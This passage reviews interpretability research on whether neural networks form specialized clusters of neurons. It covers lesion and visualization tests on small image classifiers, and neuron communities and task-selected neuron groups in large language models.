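CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes. Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of the smaller networks but used pretrained networks for ImageNet, so each ImageNet result describes a single network.

All of these networks are small or old, and none is a transformer. The paper that introduced VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, dates from 2014, and the one that introduced ResNet, in which layers add their outputs to a running total, dates from 2016.

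Hod and colleagues clustered every network in the same four ways as the digit-adding networks, using either weights or activations, and either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. The layer-by-layer graph contains only the connections between a layer and its adjacent layers. To keep the results comparable, they gave each layer as many clusters as the whole-network clustering had produced in that layer.

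Some networks use batch normalization, which rescales signals between layers. A small weight followed by a large rescaling factor can have the same influence as a large weight, so the weight graph includes that factor.

### Passes in 80 comparisons

Each of the four tests covers all 20 combinations of five network types and four clusterings. The table shows how many combinations pass each test.

| Test | Pass by Fisher statistic | Pass by effect measure |
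|---|---|---|
| Importance | 19 | 5 |
| Class range | 2 | 0 |
| Visualization score | 15 | 14 |
| Output entropy | 4 | 6 |

A result passes by the Fisher statistic if its p-value is at most 0.025, the cutoff after correcting for multiple tests. It passes by the effect measure if the value is more than two standard errors from 1 in the expected direction.

One of the four entropy passes has a p-value of 0.025, exactly at the threshold, which is 0.05 × 40/80 because 40 of the 80 tests pass. If the lesion tests and the visualization tests had separate corrections, this result would fail, and another with a p-value of 0.023 probably would too.

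These counts describe whole networks, but the Fisher statistic allows a rough estimate of the share of individual subclusters that are special. The median value for importance is 1.48, compared with 0.98 by chance. A subcluster that outranks all 19 of its random groups adds 2.71 more than the chance average. If such subclusters accounted for the whole excess and the rest behaved like random groups, about 18% of subclusters would be special. The same calculation gives 58% for the highest value, 2.54, and 4% for the lowest, 1.10.

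### Exceptional damage from a minority of subclusters

The next table gives the importance results. The first number in each cell is the Fisher statistic and the second is the effect measure.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
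| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
| VGG-style, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.97 |

The small convolutional network clustered by weights, layer by layer, is the only combination that fails by the Fisher statistic (p = 0.063). If each of its layers splits evenly into 16 subclusters, each subcluster has four neurons, and removing four neurons from a network that is 99% accurate may do too little damage to measure well.

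Four of the five passes by effect measure are in VGG-16, and the fifth is in the fully connected networks. The effect measure is below 1 in 13 of the 20 combinations. Random groups can also average below 1, so this doesn't show that the average subcluster matters less than a random group. It does rule out a large advantage for the typical subcluster in most of these networks, though clustering finds some groups that matter a great deal among many that don't.

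ResNet18 has the weakest results of the three larger designs. Its blocks add their outputs to a running total, which may let later layers compensate for a lesion and hide some of the damage, as happens in language models. One network of this design is not enough to tell whether this explains the results.

Hod and colleagues were surprised to find that the four clusterings performed about equally well. They had thought weight-based clusters might do worse, because the weights contain no direct record of how the network responds to images. They also noticed a weak tendency toward lower p-values for layer-by-layer clustering.

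Layer-by-layer clustering has the lower p-value in seven of the ten pairs in the table, while whole-network clustering has the higher Fisher statistic in seven. The lower p-values are weak evidence of greater specialization, because the same average advantage becomes more significant with more subclusters. When VGG-16 is clustered by weights, the layer-by-layer version has a far lower p-value for importance (2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ compared with 3 × 10⁻²³) but also a lower Fisher statistic. By the chi-squared formula, these p-values correspond to about 330 subclusters for layer-by-layer clustering and 80 for whole-network clustering.

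### VGG-16: more damage, spread more evenly

Lesioning subclusters that serve particular classes should harm some classes much more than others. The important subclusters in VGG-16 show the opposite pattern, with a Fisher statistic of 2.54 for importance but only 0.49 for class range when the clusters come from the whole weight graph.

A network would have nearly the same two values (2.59 and 0.47) if every subcluster did more damage than 18 of its 19 random groups but had a wider class range than only seven. The effect measures are 1.21 for damage and 0.79 for class range. A single subcluster with those values would do about 50% more damage than its average random group and have a class range about a third narrower. The other three clusterings of VGG-16 show the same pattern, with class-range Fisher statistics from 0.56 to 0.70.

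Chance can't easily explain this result, because random variation between classes grows with the damage a lesion does. If no subcluster were selective, the more damaging lesions should have had the wider ranges.

One possible reason is that the important subclusters detect features, such as edges or textures, that the network needs to recognize hundreds of classes. Another is that the clustering groups neurons with strong connections, so setting them to zero disturbs the later layers whatever the image shows. The random groups don't control for connection strength, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

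Thirty-two clusters are too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own, but this doesn't explain the result. A cluster dedicated to animals, for example, would still have a wide class range, because removing it would impair the classification of animals but not of vehicles.

### CIFAR-10: a high rank with a small effect

All 20 effect measures for class range are below 1. For ResNet18 they range from 0.96 to 0.98, values that the variation between random groups could produce by itself. For the MNIST networks they range from 0.53 to 0.70. Only two results pass by Fisher statistic, both from the CIFAR-10 networks with the weight graph. Clustering the whole graph gives a Fisher statistic of 2.12, one of the strongest results in the study, but an effect measure of 0.41, the lowest.

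A mixture of very selective and unselective subclusters doesn't fully explain this contrast. A subcluster contributes more than 1 to the effect measure only if its class range is wider than the average of its random groups. Since the overall average is 0.41, at most 41% of the subclusters can be above their random average. Even if all of these outranked all 19 random groups, they would supply only 0.41 × 3.69, or about 1.5, of the Fisher statistic. The other 59% would have to supply the remaining 0.6, which means ranking slightly better than chance with class ranges close to zero. (This calculation treats the five networks as if they had equal numbers of subclusters.)

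So many subclusters must rank fairly high while scoring well below their random average. This could happen in two ways:

- A few random groups have enormous ranges. If a layer contains a handful of crucial neurons, a random group that includes them can raise the average far above the typical group. A subcluster might then outrank 17 or 18 of its 19 random groups and still have an effect measure near zero.
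- Many lesions change nothing. Hod and colleagues trained these networks with weight decay, which shrinks weights that the network doesn't need, so some neurons may be inactive. Removing a subcluster of inactive neurons gives a class range of zero, and so does removing random groups from a layer where most neurons are inactive. If the ranking counts ties in the subcluster's favor, it puts this subcluster at the top.

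In the second case, the high Fisher statistic would reflect inactive neurons rather than specialization. Breaking ties at random and recalculating the statistic would test this. Until someone does this, the result is poor evidence that clusters serve particular classes, especially since the activation-based clusterings of the same networks have class-range Fisher statistics of 0.97 and 1.03, about what chance would give.

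### Images that excite a whole subcluster

The visualization score gives the most consistent evidence of coherence. The table again shows the Fisher statistic and then the effect measure.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
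| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
| VGG-style, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.83 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

For image classifiers, the two summaries differ for only three combinations. Both VGG networks trained on ImageNet pass under every clustering by either measure.

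The differences are small, however. In the fully connected networks, an effect measure of 1.02 or 1.03 means that a subcluster scores only about 5% higher than its random groups. In the ImageNet networks, the advantage is roughly 10–20%. Such a difference can be highly statistically significant when a network has hundreds of subclusters, but random groups of neurons would get most of the same score.

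Only the activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks stand out, scoring about twice as high as random groups. This test is not fully independent of how those clusters were formed, because the algorithm groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, or in exact opposition, and the visualization score is high when one image can push a group's neurons far from zero in either direction. But this overlap doesn't guarantee a pass, since the activation-based clusters in the small convolutional networks scored clearly lower than random groups.

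Weight-based clusters provide a more independent test. Seven of their ten combinations pass on the Fisher statistic and six on the effect measure. Some of these passes could still be due to groups of neurons with large weights, because the scores are not corrected for each neuron's maximum.

### Little agreement on class

Four of the 20 combinations have a p-value of 0.025 or less for output entropy, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance alone. But three of the four come from the same five fully connected networks, clustered in different ways, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

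The effect measures are just as mixed. The entropy of the subclusters' images differs from that of random groups' images by more than two standard errors in twelve combinations, and is lower in six of them and higher in the other six.

Some of the six passes may be due to the formula for the effect measure. Variation between groups pulls the measure below 1, which makes subclusters look more coherent in an entropy test. If entropy varies by about 13% around its mean from group to group, the expected effect measure is 0.996 even with no real difference. VGG-19 passes with that value, and VGG-16 with 0.991.

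No combination of network and clustering method passes both the class-range test and the entropy test by Fisher statistic. Only weight-based clusterings of the CIFAR-10 networks pass the class-range test, while only clusterings of the fully connected networks and one activation-based clustering of the CIFAR-10 networks pass the entropy test. If these networks had clear class-specific clusters, the same combinations should have passed both tests.

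Hod and colleagues conclude that subclusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks, but not class-specific ones. The claim that the sub-tasks are not class-specific fits the results well. The data don't fully support the claim that they are coherent, because it relies mainly on the visualization score, which can be high for neurons that detect different but compatible features.

### Changing the number of clusters

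Hod and colleagues repeated all four tests on the CIFAR-10 networks with 8 and 12 clusters to check whether the results depended on using 16. Under the same 0.025 cutoff, 13 of the 16 combinations of test and clustering method had the same outcome for all three numbers of clusters.

The three exceptions are all results that were already weak or doubtful:

| Test | Clustering | p-value, 8 clusters | p-value, 12 clusters | p-value, 16 clusters |
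|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Weights, by layer | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.021 |
| Class range | Weights, by layer | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Output entropy | Activations, by layer | 0.18 | 0.041 | 0.013 |

With 8 or 12 clusters, importance would pass in 18 of the 20 combinations instead of 19, if nothing else changed. The puzzling class-range result for the whole weight graph stays significant when the number of clusters changes, with effect measures of 0.43, 0.63 and 0.41, so the choice of 16 clusters didn't cause it.

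This is reassuring for the main results on these networks, but the range is too narrow to infer what would happen with 100 clusters, or with 8 clusters in VGG-16.

### Do clusters just collect duplicates?

A cluster of redundant neurons could pass the tests for importance and coherence without doing anything that one of its members couldn't do.

Suppose a layer has 16 neurons, four copies of a detector for each of four features, and the network works well as long as one copy of each detector remains. The algorithm groups the copies of each detector into a subcluster, so lesioning any subcluster removes a feature completely. A random group of four neurons removes all the copies of a feature only once in 455 draws, so the subcluster will almost always outrank its 19 random groups. It will also have a high visualization score, because the copies all respond most strongly to the same image. But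 if the features are edges or textures that many classes share, the subcluster will fail both tests for class.

Hod and colleagues found a similar overall pattern. Duplicates would also produce high importance and high visualization scores, so these scores can't refute the objection.

One reply is that groups of duplicates are still worth finding, because treating the four copies as a single unit makes a description of the network shorter. Hod and colleagues hold that importance and coherence together imply that a set of neurons can be described abstractly to some degree, though they accept that the description may not always be useful. This is a reason to use clustering to simplify a network, but it doesn't show that a cluster combines different neurons to perform a sub-task that none of them could perform alone.

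The other reply depends on how the networks were trained. Dropout favors redundant copies of neurons. If clusters pass the tests only because they group these copies together, they should do worse in networks trained without dropout. Hod and colleagues trained a second set of CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight decay, which allows this comparison.

The published numbers undermine it, however. The results for these unregularized networks are virtually identical in the lesion and visualization tables, although the two tables report different measurements, probably because of a copying error. The numbers most likely belong to the visualization tests, because their standard errors are small, like those of the other visualization results.

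If so, the lesion results for the unregularized networks are missing, and we can't tell whether their clusters are important. The visualization results favor the objection. Under all four clusterings, the Fisher statistic for the visualization score is lower without regularization than with it, as expected if duplicates contributed to the scores. This is not strong evidence, though, because removing weight decay changes the network in other ways. The unregularized networks were also more accurate, at 90.3–90.9% compared with 82.8–86.6%.

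In the 2020 work on pruned networks, fully connected networks were much more clusterable when trained with dropout. This gives the objection some further support, because if dropout creates copies and the algorithm groups them, clusterability would rise without any new division of labor.

A direct test would be to keep one neuron from each subcluster, remove the others, and scale up the remaining neuron's outgoing weights to compensate. If accuracy stays the same, the neurons in the subcluster were duplicates. If it falls sharply whichever neuron is kept, they contribute different things. This would also show how many of the roughly 18% of subclusters that seem specialized are more than sets of duplicates.

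### Training networks to form separate clusters

The 2022 workshop poster by Casper and colleagues describes image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) take nearly the opposite view, calling pretrained models "highly unclusterable".

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as clusterable. The earlier work on pruned networks counted a network as clusterable if it divided more cleanly than comparable networks with random weights. Golechha and colleagues want clusters that interact so little that researchers can study each one independently. A network can easily meet the first standard while its clusters still interact too much to be studied independently.

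One solution is to change the training by adding a penalty, called an enmeshment loss, that encourages the network to form clusters that don't interact. Automated measures then identify the circuit for each CIFAR-10 class, meaning the part of the network that produces the answer for that class. In the resulting networks, different clusters learn disjoint, smaller circuits for the classes.

The class-range and entropy tests mostly did not find this kind of class-specific organization in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The two sets of results use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. But they suggest that such networks can learn class-specific clusters, even though ordinary training mostly doesn't produce them. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, and a network can produce those with neurons that serve many classes.

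## Neuron groups tested in language models

Hod and colleagues experimented on networks with at most a few thousand neurons each. The openly available language model Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 in its feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer made of ordinary neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Igor Shilov and colleagues searched these neurons for clusters, which they call communities, and lesioned these communities while running the model on new prompts.

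As in the image-classifier studies, an algorithm chose the groups from a graph without being given the tasks they might serve. But this graph's edges record which neurons influence the same predictions, rather than weights or correlated activity, so the graph contains information about function from the start. Passing the tests shows that specialized groups exist in the model, but not that clustering neurons by their weights would find them.

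Many researchers avoid analyzing single neurons in language models because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Instead, they often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate set of features from the model's activity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, which makes neurons a reasonable unit in a search for specialized clusters.

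### From ten million prompts to a graph

Shilov and colleagues ran the model on ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, with some 500,000 additional prompts for code, quizzes and other special cases. They looked only at the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Each neuron gets an attribution score there:

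score = |h × ∂ ln p/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's output and p is the probability of the token the model ranks highest. The product of h and the derivative of ln p with respect to h estimates how much ln p would change if h were set to zero. A neuron with an output of 2 and a derivative of 0.5 scores 1, so removing it should reduce the token's probability to about 37% of its former value. If the derivative were −0.5, removing the neuron should raise the probability by the same factor. The estimate assumes that ln p changes linearly with h, so it can be wrong for large changes, but scoring all neurons takes only one forward and one backward pass.

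For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers and left out the last two layers, where influence is spread over more neurons. They checked the scores against 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier research had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. Forty neurons drawn at random from that layer would include 0.08 of them on average.

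Two neurons get an edge if they appear together in the top fives more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 50 shared prompts would be more than 12 standard deviations above expectation. For two neurons that each appear on a million prompts, the expected overlap is 100,000, and 40 extra prompts would be well within chance variation. The edge weight is the number of standard deviations above expectation, or z-score. Shilov and colleagues kept only edges with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

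### Leiden communities at six resolutions

The Leiden algorithm then searches for a division of the graph into communities that maximizes a score. In the version used here, each pair of neurons in the same community adds its edge weight minus a constant γ, called the resolution. A pair without an edge subtracts γ. Grouping neurons therefore raises the score only if they are densely connected, and a higher γ requires denser connections.

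Suppose neurons A and B have an edge of 300, B and C an edge of 280, and A and C an edge of 100. At γ = 128, grouping all three gives 680 − 3 × 128 = 296, the highest possible total. At γ = 256, the same group gives −88, while A and B alone give 44, so C drops out. At γ = 512, each neuron is on its own. Unlike spectral clustering, the method doesn't need the number of clusters fixed in advance, and it can find groups of a few neurons among hundreds of thousands.

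In the example, B can belong to only one community at γ = 256, even though it is strongly tied to C. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by running the algorithm at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooling the results, so a neuron could belong to different communities at different resolutions. They discarded communities with more than 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always-on" neurons, which were in the top five for more than 20% of prompts, from their communities.

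### Testing a community on a prompt

The image-classifier studies examined subclusters because whole clusters were too large to lesion. These communities are small enough to test across several layers at once. On each new prompt where at least one member of a community is among the top-scoring neurons, Shilov and colleagues choose a span of the layers that contain its members and carry out three lesions in those layers, always by setting outputs to zero:

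| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model gives one token a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the lesion cut that probability to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means that the lesion cut it to about 82%.

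The layer-necessity test checks whether the prediction fails when the community is removed along with the other neurons in the chosen layers. Without this check, a sufficiency result could be meaningless, because if those layers contribute nothing to the prediction, keeping any six of their neurons, or none, would preserve it.

The sufficiency test is demanding within the chosen layers because it removes the normal output of nearly all of the 14,336 neurons in each. But the attention heads and all the other layers keep working, so a community that passes accounts only for what a few layers of neurons add to a prediction, which is much less than the whole prediction.

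A community also has many chances to pass on the same prompt, because one successful span of layers is enough. If its members lie in six layers, there are 21 possible spans (six of one layer, five of two successive layers among the six, and so on). With twelve layers, there are 78. Some communities will pass by luck, so the results need a control.

### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community of neurons seems to favor words that begin with a vowel sound after "an", such as "essential" rather than "crucial". When the community passed the tests, the prompt almost always ended in "an".

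A community that works on only a small share of such prompts could also produce that result. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the community's six members, in layers 2 to 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", drawn regardless of whether the community had passed on them.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the probability of the original top token |
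|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. Keeping only six of these neurons, plus four always-on neurons, preserves most predictions, while removing the six disrupts most predictions. The top token's probability originally averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is severe. For "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33. Removing six random neurons usually changes almost nothing, although random neurons are a weak control for neurons with such high attribution scores.

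Oddly, removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers, possibly because the other neurons still promote words that fit the meaning, including "crucial", when only the six are removed. Removing those other neurons too ends that influence.

The model can still make some of the same predictions after losing all six. The word "example" follows "to give you an" so often that other parts of the model can predict it.

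The evidence for specialization is less complete than the evidence for necessity and sufficiency. The list includes only prompts that meet all three conditions, so it would omit a prompt if removing the six neurons disrupted an unrelated prediction but keeping them was not enough to preserve it. A table showing how much removing the neurons damages predictions on other kinds of prompts would settle whether they are specialized.

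### Which members matter

Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. For each subset, they disabled everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so they are named here by layer.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
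| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but the other five do just as well without it. Lesioning the six one at a time in this setting would hide their importance, as with the backup heads in GPT-2-small. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because several neurons push toward the same outcome and enough of the others can make up for a missing one.

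The result also bears on the objection that clusters just collect duplicates. The six neurons are not exact copies, since they contribute unequally and some pairs work much better than others. But two of them can do nearly everything the community does, so it has more neurons than the task requires.

Other communities are organized differently. One has seven neurons in four layers and helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as Delta.exe, the model completes "should check the" with "Delta". Without the seven neurons, it predicts "location" with a probability of 0.85. In the corresponding subset test, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six can't replace it. When a set passes as a group, its score therefore doesn't show whether its members are interchangeable or whether it depends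 on one of them.

### How many prompts the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues tested the pooled communities on about 8.9 million new prompts. They called a prompt "explained" if at least one community passed all three tests on it.

| Requirement | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, no more than 16 neurons in the community | 6.7% |

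A single community has to pass in all the required layers, so the 3.3% is good evidence that small groups can work together across much of the model on some prompts.

The best single resolution, γ = 256, covers 5.74% of prompts, a little over half of the 10.28% covered by all six together. Adding eight more resolutions would raise coverage only to 10.37%, so testing too few resolutions does not explain why the remaining prompts are uncovered.

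The main control comes from a smaller experiment with communities found on one million prompts. Shilov and colleagues took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons within each layer. This preserved each community's size and layers, and how often each neuron appeared. Up to 10,000 real communities explained 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for up to 10,000 shuffled ones.

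This comparison is stricter than one with random neurons, because the shuffled communities contain only neurons from successful communities. It also corrects for the many spans each community could match. The 7-percentage-point difference depends on which neurons are grouped together.

The 2.91% probably arises because a prompt counts if a community passes in just one layer, where the community may have only one neuron. A neuron that passes by itself will usually still pass after the shuffle moves it to another community, so part of the coverage for "at least one layer" reflects single neurons rather than groups. Requiring four layers excludes these cases, but the shuffled figure is only for at least one layer. A shuffled figure for four or more layers would test more directly whether groups matter.

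The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons. Ranking them by activation strength alone gave communities that explained 2.5% to 2.8% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Ranking them by the derivative alone gave communities that explained 6.31%. As in Le and Li's comparison, activity alone is a poor guide to which neurons a prediction depends on.

### Coverage is not a pass rate

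The 10.3% coverage is the share of prompts that the communities explain, not the share of communities that passed. If one of 1,000 proposed communities explained 10% of prompts and the rest explained none, coverage would be 10% but the pass rate would be 0.1%. Coverage would also be 10% if each community explained a different 0.01% of prompts, but then all 1,000 would have passed.

Coverage is uneven across communities. At γ = 256, ten communities explain about 1.5% of all prompts, roughly a quarter of what that resolution covers. A community that handles a common English pattern such as "an" raises coverage far more than one that handles a rare phrase.

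Shilov and colleagues write of "thousands of candidate communities" but don't give the total or the number that never passed. The closest figure is 5,281, the number of communities at γ = 256 that explain at least ten new prompts. Without the number of candidates at that resolution, we can't calculate a pass rate to compare with the rough estimate that 18% of subclusters in image classifiers are special.

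Ten prompts is also a low threshold for a test set of 8.9 million. Counting how many shuffled communities reach ten would show how many of the 5,281 to expect by chance. It would help to know how often each community passed among the prompts on which it was tested, as is known in one case from the 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

A prompt without an explanation is equally hard to interpret, because the model may use thousands of neurons for it, or the search may have missed a small group. Shilov and colleagues point out that the ten million prompts may contain too few examples of a behavior, or that the attribution scores may miss the right neurons. They also tested only the last position of each prompt. In "2+5=", for instance, some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions, and no community could include that step.

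### Automated labels

There were too many communities to study each as closely as the one for "an", so Shilov and colleagues used gpt-5.6-terra, an OpenAI language model, to label the 5,281 communities. For each community, the model received up to 100 prompts on which the community had passed, along with the predictions before and after the lesion, and chose one of 23 labels. The researchers combined these labels into eight classes. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts explained by the labeled communities.

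| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "take into account" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding down the word "salt" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promoting words about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Continuing "arch" as "archives" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
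| Retrieval and computation | Adding two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | Varied effects after one trigger word | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of these functions are narrow. One community of six neurons promotes "each" when it begins the phrase "each other", but not in other contexts. Another consists of two neurons in a single layer that suppress the word "fraction". Removing them raises the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. A visualization of what excites those neurons might never have revealed this, because they affect a word the model tends not to produce.

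A few communities do something closer to calculation. One with 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 contributes to products, prime factors and conversions from kilometers to miles. Its role in such different-looking prompts is better evidence of a shared operation than a role in just one template would be.

The instructions may have made the communities look more coherent than they are. They allow the label for "no shared trigger and no shared effect" only when nothing else fits. They also report that two of the vaguer labels applied to about 5% and 1.5% of 1,378 communities reviewed by hand, and warn against using either much more often. Each request covered a single community, so the model could not check how often it used those labels, and the warning could only make it less likely to choose them. The 5.3% of communities classed as "other" is therefore a poor estimate of how many lack a clear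 function.

The model also received only prompts on which the community had passed, and it might find a pattern in a shuffled community's prompts too. Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrations that "may be inaccurate or overly broad" and base their main claim on the lesions.

### Groups chosen by task

Another way to find specialized neurons is to start from tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Pengrui Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20, covering arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9).

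Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is". The attribution score multiplies the difference in a neuron's output between the two prompts by the neuron's influence on the choice between the two answers. A neuron that responds to the plural scores low if the model's answer doesn't depend on that neuron. For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons that favor the correct answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

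The lesion test has three steps:

1. Choose the neurons on one task, such as agreement between subject and verb.
2. Run the model on a different task, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself" after a name.
3. Replace the chosen neurons' outputs with the outputs they would have for the other prompt of the pair, and record the fall in accuracy.

Testing on a different task avoids most double dipping. The results below are average drops in percentage points over the six models.

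| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Neurons identified with one language task matter for other language tasks but hardly at all for reasoning, and reasoning neurons hardly matter for language. Formal and physical reasoning show the same pattern less clearly. For social reasoning, the differences are in the same direction but are not statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). With only nine social tasks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

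The size of these drops depends on the replacement value, because output from the opposite prompt pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using means and zeros as the replacement values. The table shows the drops on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Output from the opposite prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
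| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting the same neurons to mean values or zero lowered accuracy in other domains by no more than 0.7 points on average. The pattern of specialization therefore remains, but the damage is much smaller. The 20.4 points for language measure how strongly the chosen neurons can steer the model between two answers, and overstate how much the model loses when those neurons carry no information.

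Specialization is also a matter of degree. When Han and colleagues widened the selection in the same model from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the drop within a domain grew from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but the drop in other domains also grew, from about 2 to nearly 17. The most influential neurons are fairly specific to one domain, while lower-ranked ones serve several.

Some tasks within a domain are very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun ("this hat", "these hats"), and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Damage that spreads between such tasks is weak evidence about the domain as a whole. Han and colleagues controlled for similar wording when measuring which neurons the tasks share, but not when measuring the effects of lesions. A more convincing test would be to lesion the neurons for agreement and test only less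 similar language tasks, such as naming the category that sapphires belong to.

As a further check, the analysis of shared neurons was run on GPT-2-small, which does well on the language tasks but gets fewer than one in ten pairs right in the reasoning domains. Its neurons grouped weakly by domain, and the grouping nearly disappeared when the language tasks were left out. The prompts alone therefore don't produce the pattern. But attribution scores mean little on a task the model can't do, so this result doesn't show how a small model would organize these abilities if it had them.

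These groups are much larger than the communities in Llama-3.1-8B. A selection for one task has more than a thousand neurons, and much of the effect of lesioning it carries over to related tasks. A community has at most 128 neurons and often handles a single phrase. Both results can be true, since a domain may draw on many small groups. Running both methods on the same model would show whether the neurons of one community tend to fall within one domain's selection.

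### Communities of whole weight matrices

In a third study, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped much larger parts of Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three related models with about 7 billion weights each. These parts, which they call modules, are whole weight matrices. Each layer has seven, and a single matrix in a feed-forward block connects to thousands of neurons.

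To build the graph, they pruned the model separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, removing the weights that seemed to matter least, and recorded how much of each matrix survived. ChatGPT 3.5 listed which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required. Two matrices were strongly connected if they were important for the same skills. The Louvain algorithm, a predecessor of Leiden, then sorted the matrices into communities.

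The communities differed in their mix of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills themselves by the matrices they share, the clusters matched the standard categories of cognitive science no better than chance. The scores stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Han and colleagues grouped their tasks by shared neurons and got 0.78 on the same kind of scale. The studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but Bhandari and colleagues used coarser units (whole matrices instead of neurons) and less precise descriptions of tasks (lists of skills from ChatGPT 3.5 instead of pairs of prompts that differ in one word).

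Bhandari and colleagues tested whether a community has its own function by training the community further instead of lesioning it. They chose questions that matched the community's skills and adjusted only its matrices. For comparison, they adjusted the same number of other matrices, all matrices, or none.

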